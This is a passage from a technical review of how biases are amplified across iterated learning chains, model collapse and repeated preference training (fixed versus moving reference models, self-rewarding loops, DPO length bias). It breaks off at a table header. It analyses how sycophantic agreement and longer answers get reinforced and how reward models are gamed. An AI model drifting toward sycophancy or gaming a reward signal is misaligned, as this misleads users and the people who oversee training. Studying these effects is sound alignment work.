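In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues showed a model a few trials listing which objects were present and whether a light came on. The model had to say whether each of five objects switched the light on, did not, or remained undetermined, which gives $3^5 = 243$ possible rules. It then used its rule to write new trials for the next generation. They ran these chains with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B. Nearly all the probability eventually concentrated on one rule, and this happened faster at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model stick to its most likely words.

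The researchers planted a bias by renaming the last object "screen" and adding the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the prompt. This hint has nothing to do with the rule, but it made the model more likely to answer "off" for that object. The researchers tested six versions of the hint, which varied in strength. When the evidence was weak, with only one object that switched on the light, five of the six versions left the model almost certain that the answer was "off". With four such objects, the evidence counteracted the hint better. The hint stayed in the prompt at every generation, so it acted on every learner as a prior does, but a repeated sentence may work differently from a bias that a model acquired in training.

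A further test compared three kinds of chain: one with no selection step, one in which the model checked its own rule against the eight examples that started the chain, and one in which an external program did the checking. The correct rule had the screen off, but the starting examples fitted an alternative rule equally well.

| Model | Selection step | Starting examples explained (of 8) | Rules with screen off | Rules with screen off that explain all 8 |
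|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | None | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Model's own check | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | External check | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer version) | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Model's own check | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | External check | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | Model's own check | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | External check | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
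| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| | External check | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

The external check made the final rules more accurate for every model, but it could not reduce the planted bias, because a rule with the bias explained the examples as well as one without it. Similarly, a rater who judges only whether answers are correct would not stop answer length from drifting. However, the experiment covered only ten correct rules. Both kinds of check also brought back the starting examples at every generation, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the repeated data, which the convergence theorem excludes.

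In the second experiment, models invented acronyms and the words they stood for. In each generation, the model read 20 old examples and wrote 20 new ones. Language models tend to favour common words, so Ren and colleagues counted how many acronyms were themselves common English words. The chains started with 2 to 10 such acronyms out of 20. Without a filter, chains from four of the five starting points ended at 93–98% common words, and those from the fifth ended at 44%. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms held the final share to 22–50%, roughly the starting range. Even with this filter, the model kept writing common words that were not in its examples. Filters could also steer the length of acronyms, which averaged 5 to 8 letters when the filter favoured long common words and about 4 when it favoured short ones.

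### Fine-tuning on generated text

In-context chains don't change a model's weights, but preference training does, so research on model collapse is a closer comparison. Model collapse is the decline of models trained on text from earlier models, in which rare words and constructions tend to disappear and the output narrows. Chance explains part of this decline. If a phrase has a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing in each of 50,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none, so the next model's training text doesn't include it. A trait found in 30% of passages is not at similar risk, because chance would typically change its share by only about 0.2 percentage points per generation.

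*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests predictions from iterated learning on two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. Each new model therefore started with the same prior and received only text from the previous one, as the theorem requires. One condition kept all the passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger language model scored highest. Passages scored higher if they could be used to answer questions, did not contradict themselves and kept their meaning when summarized.

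The main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Human-written text scored 0.43. The table gives the average scores for LLaMA-2.

| Generation | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Without a quality filter, the score rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting point. Anyone who stopped the study at the third generation would have concluded that self-training makes language more systematic. Mistral's score also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, and then fell to 0.34, while the quality filter kept it at 0.47. The random filter made almost no difference, so the quality filter helped because of the text it selected, not because it left less text.

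The researchers also started a chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, to check that the early rise was more than a clean-up of messy data. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but the rise of 0.02 is weak evidence, because final scores varied by 0.04 (from 0.29 to 0.33) across the five unfiltered runs with ordinary text. They note that, with so few runs (five per condition), their 95% bootstrap intervals would contain the true value only about 81–83% of the time.

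Other features changed in one direction throughout. In a set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and some late passages contained words like "goed" and "swimmed". The quality filter slowed the rise, but the share still reached 0.71.

It is less clear that these chains converged on the models' prior. The paper takes the final text to show that prior, but does not measure the prior separately. The base models learned mostly from human writing, so a prior full of "goed" would be surprising, and it seems at least as likely that the chains exaggerated the prior. The method of generating text probably contributed to this. The main runs used a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely words, which favours probable text at every generation even without a filter. Lower temperatures produced more regular verbs by the tenth generation (0.92 at 0.5, against 0.81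 at 1.0).

### Measuring a model's prior

If language models behave like sampling learners, researchers can use a chain to measure the models' priors directly, as psychologists have done with people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave the model a man's age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again in a fresh prompt. Each task used 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

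GPT-4's most common predictions for lifespans, film earnings, baking times and similar quantities matched those from earlier chains of people. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate. In a task about causes and effects, Zhu and Griffiths tested the measured prior on new questions. Predictions from a Bayesian model using that prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 and 0.79 in two versions of the task, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a model that assumed no preference. The improvement is modest, but this is one of the few checks in this literature that does not reuse the chain's own data.

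In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. Its prediction then set the odds for the next ten flips, forming a chain. The chains drifted to the extremes, as they would under a prior that most coins always land heads or always land tails. Chains of people had shown a similar pattern.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a learner with no prior would do the same. Suppose it simply repeats the proportion it saw. With $\omega$ heads in the last $N$ flips, the next sample is

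$$\omega' \sim \text{Binomial}\left(N, \frac{\omega}{N}\right)$$

Eventually a sample comes out all heads or all tails, and the chain stays there. The average proportion of heads across runs does not change, so a chain that starts at 30% heads ends at all heads 30% of the time. This happens quickly. If $\theta$ is the current proportion of heads, then $\theta(1-\theta)$ is zero only at the two extremes. When $N = 10$, its average shrinks by a tenth per step, so 28% of it is left after 12 steps.

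To address this, Cui and Yu vary the starting point, because a sampling learner's final predictions should not depend on it. GPT-4o-mini's did, and its chains ended at all heads about as often as their starting proportions implied. The final predictions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not depend on the starting point, but they did not cluster at the extremes. GPT-4o always went to all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. On life expectancy, no model's final predictions depended on the starting point. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so they offer another explanation for its coin result without ruling out the first. If a model's final predictions depend on the starting point, it is not sampling from a posterior in the way the theorem needs. Passing this test does not show that a model is sampling, however, because a maximising learner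 can pass it too.

The coin example also shows that chance alone can push a behaviour to an extreme, especially when samples are small. This is another reason to repeat a chain before calling the result amplification.

### How well the Bayesian assumption fits

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the assumption without a chain of separate learners. When the order of the data does not matter, as with coin flips, a Bayesian learner's prediction must satisfy

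$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

where $z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far. The learner may write the next few observations itself before it predicts a later one, but on average this must not change the prediction, because it has learned nothing new. A model that fails this test treats its own output as evidence, much like the jurors who counted the same trial twice.

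Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and let them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, failures became common. All but one of the models also failed with continuous numbers, and both models tested on simple medical records written in words failed. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than an older GPT-3 model on coin flips. If so, models that have already had preference training would fit the theory less well than base models. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

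A chain whose long-run distribution does not depend on its starting point may also converge to something other than a prior. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) had a model repeatedly redraw one part of a description given the other parts. They note that a model's answers need not fit any single joint distribution. If every value always has some chance of being drawn, the chain still has a unique long-run distribution, but that distribution is a compromise among inconsistent answers.

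For this kind of reason, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid the word "prior" and speak of attractors, the states towards which a chain tends. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Open-ended instructions pulled texts more strongly towards an attractor than constrained ones, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Fine-tuning could move an attractor or change its strength. Unlike the theorem, this account does not predict exactly where a chain will end, but it requires only a measured behaviour and several starting points.

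Including people in the chain can change its outcome. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of players learned an invented language and used it to identify objects. Pairs of language models ended up with less varied languages than pairs of people, and more often used one word for several objects. When a person played with a model, the resulting language was closer to those of human pairs. This would be expected if the people had stronger preferences than the models, but the study had only 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs.

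Ren and colleagues argue that any method that makes the predecessor's examples more likely pushes a model in the same direction as Bayes' rule, even if developers stop training early. But supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of behaviours mostly teaches the model to reproduce that mixture. If 30% of the examples agree with the user, the new model will tend to agree about 30% of the time, rather than settle on one behaviour as a maximising learner would. Large training sets therefore preserve common traits fairly well unless some other influence changes them. This could explain why traits that had grown once in Roe and colleagues' supervised runs often failed to grow again.

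Preference training adds such a push at every round, and often lets it build up in the weights. The theory, the in-context experiments and the fine-tuning runs in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* all start each learner afresh, so a bias can pass from one learner to the next only through the examples. Ren and colleagues also report a DPO experiment in which answers grew longer, but their proof does not cover it because the model kept its updated weights from round to round.

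## Fixed and moving reference models

A round of training can use the previous round's model as its reference as well as its starting point. The same reward then shifts the optimal policy again in every round, whereas with a fixed reference model it does so only once.

### The reference model as a prior

The best policy for a single round gives each answer the reference model's probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. An answer that is rare under the reference model therefore needs a much higher reward to become likely than a common answer needs to stay likely.

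The training objective fits the same reading, because it can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}\right) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof, which replaces $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ and collects the terms. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, raising the objective requires bringing the policy closer to the posterior $\pi^{*}$. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior with the closest member of a limited family of distributions. Here, the family is the set of policies that the network can express.

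Without the penalty there is no prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a training method that tried every possible answer.

Filtering is another way to sample from such a posterior. If a developer let the reference model write answers and kept each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the kept answers would follow $\pi^{*}$ exactly. A round of preference training therefore amounts to selecting from the reference model's output. An exactly trained policy also resembles a sampling learner, since it produces answers in proportion to their posterior probability. As $\beta$ shrinks, it becomes more like a maximising learner.

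The term $e^{r/\beta}$, which the Bayesian reading treats as evidence, can be inaccurate. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and a shared liking for agreeable answers enters the formula in the same way as a liking for correct ones. The Bayesian reading also describes only where training should end, so it does not explain, for example, why reward in Bai and colleagues' experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

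### How a constant bias adds up

Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$, and $\pi_t$ the policy at the end of that round. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", which saves writing out the rescaling. With a fixed reference model, every round starts from the same prior:

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_T(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the latest reward appears. Earlier rounds can still matter indirectly, for example because their policies generated the answers used to train the latest reward model.

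With a moving reference model, the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next, so $\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\,e^{r_t/\beta}$. Substituting this formula into itself until only the initial policy is left gives

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\right)$$

Now the rewards of all the rounds add up. If the reward $r$ never changes, the sum over $T$ rounds is $Tr$, and the optimum is the same as for a single round with a penalty weight of $\beta/T$. For example, ten rounds with a weight of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round with a weight of 0.01.

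For a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, it is easiest to work with odds. Suppose that answers with the behaviour all score the same amount higher than answers without it, and write $\delta$ for that advantage divided by $\beta$. If $p_t$ is the probability of the behaviour after round $t$, a moving reference model gives

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,T\delta}$$

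while a fixed one gives the same formula with $\delta$ in place of $T\delta$. The table shows a behaviour that starts at 30% and has an advantage of $\delta = 0.5$. Each round with a moving reference model multiplies the odds by 1.65.

| Rounds | Fixed reference model | Moving reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 41% | 98% |

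A very small rater bias can produce these numbers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of $\delta = 0.5$ is a reward difference of 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with that bias picks the agreeing answer 51.2% of the time. A developer would need around 6,000 comparisons to distinguish that rater from an unbiased one.

The penalty would not reveal the problem either, because in this example the distance from the previous policy never exceeds about 0.03, while the distance from the initial policy reaches 1.1 by the tenth round.

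Using each posterior as the next prior is correct Bayesian practice as long as each update uses new evidence. A rater's constant bias is the same evidence every time, and training with a moving reference model counts it again in each round, much as Navarro and colleagues' jurors counted the same trial twice. Random rating errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After ten rounds, a constant bias has grown tenfold and the random error about threefold. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way of merging models in repeated DPO, warns that errors from noisy preferences pass into the next reference model and may then grow. The formula supports this warning but suggests that consistent errors are a greater danger than random ones.

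A consistent preference for better answers also adds up. On a given prompt, the answer with the highest total reward eventually becomes dominant, provided that the initial policy could produce it. Suppose a rater values correctness at 1.0 and agreement at 0.6. A correct answer that contradicts the user then gets a higher reward than a wrong one that agrees, and after enough rounds the wrong one nearly disappears. If the rater values agreement at 1.1, the wrong answer becomes dominant instead. A single round would leave a mixture in both cases.

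A mistake also lasts longer with a moving reference model than with a fixed one. Suppose that after ten rounds the developer finds raters with no preference for agreement. In the next round, the optimal rate of agreement returns to 30% with a fixed reference model but stays at 98% with a moving one. Undoing the change would then take ten rounds of an equally strong preference against agreement. Resetting the weights to the initial policy would not help if the reference model did not change.

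### Reference models that move part of the way

Developers can also choose something in between. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study reference models of the form

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\; \pi_0^{\,1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ keeps the reference model fixed and $\alpha = 1$ moves it completely. With a constant advantage $\delta$, the change in the log-odds since the start follows a simple rule: each round keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the change so far and adds $\delta$. It therefore levels off at

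$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, the behaviour ends at 54% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 84% with $\alpha = 0.8$ and 98% with $\alpha = 0.9$. Partial anchoring limits the bias, but the limit may be too high to be much use if the reference model mostly follows the policy.

Chen and colleagues prove related results for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. In IPO, an answer's reward is its probability of beating a rival answer, so it depends on where the rivals come from. Chen and colleagues draw some rivals from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. If raters' preferences form a consistent ranking, in which larger gaps in rank mean clearer preferences, a fully moving reference model shifts all the probability to the top answer. A partly moving one leaves some probability on other answers, but less as $\alpha$ rises or the penalty weight falls.

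Preferences do not always form a ranking. Raters as a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance if they judge each pair by a different quality. No answer is then preferred to both of the others, and Chen and colleagues show that a fully moving reference model can make the policy cycle among the three indefinitely. The policy settles if the anchoring and the penalty are strong enough. During such a cycle, a measured bias could rise over a few rounds and later fall without any change in the raters.

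To see how common these patterns might be, the researchers used human ratings from the public HelpSteer dataset to build preference tables for sets of four answers. They ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking and 118 with cycles. With stronger updates or a larger $\alpha$, the policies for ranked tables ended up close to a single answer, and those for cyclic tables swung more widely on average. The researchers trained no language model, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show that real training gets that far. The cycles are also partly a product of the method, because the researchers randomly chose which quality to compare each pair on.

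### A model that rewards its own likely answers

So far the initial policy's leaning has entered the formula only once, and only the rater's bias has grown. This changes when the reward comes from the model itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the latest policy, which is also the reference model for the next round. This loop simplifies systems that prompt a model to grade its own answers. In those systems, a model might well give a low grade to an answer it was likely to write, so results about log-probability need not carry over.

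Putting $r_t = \log \pi_t$ into the update for a moving reference model gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\; e^{\,\log \pi_t/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

Each exact round raises the policy to a power greater than one. With $\beta = 1$, it squares every probability and rescales. If the initial policy favours one of two answers by 55% to 45%, that answer's share rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds. The log-odds double each round, whereas a constant external bias adds the same amount to them each round. A larger $\beta$ slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With $\beta = 10$, the share takes 29 rounds to reach 96%.

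A fixed reference model helps less when the reward is the latest policy's log-probability than when the reward is constant. If the reference model stays at $\pi_0$, the new log-odds are the initial log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the latest log-odds, so their growth is limited only if $\beta$ is greater than one. With $\beta = 2$, an answer that starts at 55% settles at 60%. With $\beta = 1$, its log-odds grow by the same amount each round, and it reaches 90% after ten rounds and keeps rising.

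These figures are for two single answers, but real behaviours can be worded in many ways. Squaring applies to each wording separately, so it favours behaviours that the model expresses in only a few ways. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers correct the user, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and 40% agree, spread evenly over ten. After one round with $\beta = 1$, only about 2% of answers correct the user. Long answers are at a disadvantage for a similar reason, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Some methods avoid this by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length.

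Fu and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove a bound on how often the final policy lacks confidence in its own favourite answer, and one term of this bound falls exponentially with the number of rounds. That term contains the initial policy's condition number,

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\max_y \pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is large when even the most likely answer has a low probability. From this, they argue that the loop overcomes a poor start, and that this is a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases.

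The condition number measures how confident the initial policy is, regardless of whether it is right. Suppose one model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and another gives the sycophantic answer 55% of the time. Both have a condition number of 1.82, which four exact rounds reduce to 1.04. Both meet the theorem's standard for success, but one is now correct 96% of the time and the other is sycophantic 96% of the time. Over repeated rounds, the strength of the initial preference matters less and its direction determines the outcome, so models that start at 51% and 55% end up in the same place, while models that start at 51% and 49% end up at opposite extremes. The loop therefore exaggerates the model prior, although it would also remove a sycophantic tendency that started below 50%.

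Even for confidence, the improvement with more rounds is modest. The theorem assumes some minimum confidence $c$, which the policy never falls below on any prompt or in any round, including the start. It follows that $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in each round. The second term, which fades, is therefore never larger than the first, which stays, and repeating the round can at most halve the bound.

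Experiments fit the sharpening account better. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models on reasoning problems without correct answers to check against. The rewards included the probability a model gave its own answer, the sharpness of its word-by-word predictions, and the agreement among several of its answers. With every method they ran, performance rose and then fell. They conclude that such rewards sharpen whatever the model initially preferred, which helps if the model is more confident when it is correct and hurts otherwise. The timing of the collapse depended more on the initial model than on the training settings. On small sets of problems, however, training avoided the collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong.

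### What a fixed reference model preserves

A fixed reference model limits change of any kind, including improvement, so a small distance from the initial policy is a sign of good behaviour only if the initial policy behaved well. Suppose the initial policy agrees with mistaken users 90% of the time, and raters prefer corrections by 0.5 in units of $r/\beta$. With a fixed reference model, agreement falls to 85% and stays there in all later rounds. With a moving reference model, it falls to 55% after four rounds and 6% after ten.

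The restriction is tightest for answers that the initial policy rarely gives. If a good answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and has an advantage of 3 in the same units, its probability rises only to 2% with a fixed reference model, but to 89% after three rounds with a moving one. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the reference model gives the preferred answer almost no probability and the penalty for producing it can become arbitrarily large. The paper's method trains models that work with images on progressively harder examples and updates the reference model during training.

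A lower penalty weight would also loosen the restriction, but training can then stall. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the initial policy would find the best answer within about six attempts on average. They train this policy by a standard reinforcement learning method with a fixed reference model. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty does not prevent the policy from first moving toward answers that are merely decent. The best answer becomes extremely rare even as the average reward rises, and with so few examples to reinforce, training can stall for an exponentially long time. The 41% in the example above assumes that optimisation finishes, which may not happen in practice.

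Updating the reference model gets around this by allowing a strong penalty in each round. In the exact case, Huang and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta \log C}{T}$$

where $C$ is the average number of attempts the initial policy needs to produce a best answer. "Best" here means highest-scoring under the reward in use. If that reward favours sycophancy, the same guarantee applies to sycophantic answers, because moving reference models amplify a bias by the same process that makes them efficient.

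### Experiments with updated reference models

Some developers update their reference models. Huang and colleagues list the methods behind the Kimi models among those that do this, and note that standard DPO and IPO do not. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs on reasoning problems, the penalty for moving away from the reference model came to dominate the objective, and the policy almost stopped changing. To fix this, the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They kept the penalty because it made training more stable and helped preserve variety in the answers.

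Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resetting the reference model is equivalent to lowering $\beta$ if only the optimum matters, but that this equivalence fails in practice. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and later judged the finished summaries. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a model's summary to a reference summary. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

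| Model | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, with resets | DPO, fixed | DPO, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four GRPO comparisons and made little difference to DPO. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also tried a range of penalty weights with a fixed reference model, and none matched the resets. Their explanation is that the reward climbed quickly after each reset and then levelled off, and further training moved the policy to a region where the reward model made fewer mistakes. The next stretch of training started from there.

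This is evidence against the simplest reading of the formula, in which the errors of an unchanged reward model accumulate. It is weaker evidence about biases shared by raters and reward model, because the gold model was both the rater and the judge. If it scored longer summaries higher, a policy that learned to write them would have counted as better.

The advantage of resets also depended on the task. In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models to follow general instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as rater and judge. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference model at the smallest size (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly worse at the middle size (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse at the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). A method that penalises large gradients and uses no reference model beat both at every size.

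In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during a single run on a fixed set of preference comparisons. They either blended some of the policy's weights into it at every step or replaced it with the policy after a set number of steps. They applied both versions to DPO, IPO and KTO, and GPT-4 judged the outputs against those of the same methods with a fixed reference model. Across three sizes of Pythia model and two tasks, replacing the reference model won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 cases, while blending did so in only 10.

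They also examined overoptimisation by plotting answer quality, as scored by GPT-4, against the policy's distance from its starting point. With a fixed reference model, quality began to fall as the distance grew. Updating the reference model let the policy move further before quality fell, and the policy scored higher at the same distance. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the DPO objective, which flattens as the policy moves away from its reference model and so makes mistakes hard to reverse. They argue that updating the reference model restores the slope. Ackermann and colleagues found no comparable benefit for DPO, so the explanation is still unsettled.

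None of these experiments measured sycophancy, but one set of results suggests that replacing the reference model may make answers longer. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. It has a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the result would be if the competing answers were equally long. For DPO on the Instruct version of Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, replacing the reference model raised the raw rate from 37.9% to 47.2% but the length-controlled rate only from 40.3% to 42.8%, probably because the answers had become longer and GPT-4 favored them for it. However, the baseline figures came from another group's runs, and the gap between the two measures was smaller for IPO and KTO. On the base version of Llama 3, which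 had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, the two rates for DPO rose by similar amounts, the raw rate from 15.5% to 25.7% and the length-controlled rate from 18.2% to 27.7%.

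## Answer length over rounds of automated rating

Researchers have measured answer length round by round more often than any other bias, partly because a program can count it. Length also has no natural ceiling, unlike the rate at which a model agrees with its users, which cannot exceed 100%.

The formula for a moving reference model gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose that answer lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and that the reward rises by $b$ for each extra token (a word or piece of a word). With exact training, each round then adds

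$$\frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}$$

tokens to the average answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 100$ and $b = 0.0005$, that is 50 tokens per round. The rater bias behind this growth is as small as in the earlier example, a 51.2% chance of picking an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival. With a fixed reference model, answers gain 50 tokens once and then stop growing. With a moving one they gain 500 over ten rounds, and more if lengths become more varied as they increase.

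### Why raters and training favour length

Preference datasets lean slightly towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human ratings of long answers to general questions. The figure was 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes served as ratings, and 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic set of dialogues.

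The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on these datasets relied on length much more heavily. Among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs and scored the two answers almost equally. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Balancing the data so that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones did not reliably help. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

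Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, against 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned rewards. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, though, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model worked less well on all three tasks, even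 where those answers were longer than the trained model's.

All these runs used a fixed reference model, which affected length unevenly. Tripling the penalty weight cut the growth in answer length on WebGPT from 130 tokens to 20, but it shortened the final answers on Stack Exchange only from 257 tokens to 250 and did not shorten them on RLCD.

DPO lengthens answers too. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models on two human-rated datasets with only a small length bias. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a set of dialogues from Anthropic, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and those with a smaller penalty weight wrote the longest.

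Part of the cause may lie in the DPO loss, because the log-ratio $h(y)$ of policy to reference model is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If every token becomes slightly more likely, a 200-token answer gains twice as much as a 100-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and learns too little from short, sound ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO is sensitive to length and proposes a corrected loss, which shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance. If these accounts are right, DPO can add its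 own length bias to any that comes from the raters.

### A model that grades its own answers

The best-known measurements over several rounds come from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of preference training then had four steps:

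1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of five, three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a pair for DPO, unless their grades were equal.

The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues tested each version on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked how often the model's grades ranked two answers in the same order as humans did. They give no unit for length, but AlpacaEval counts characters.

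| Version | Average length | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
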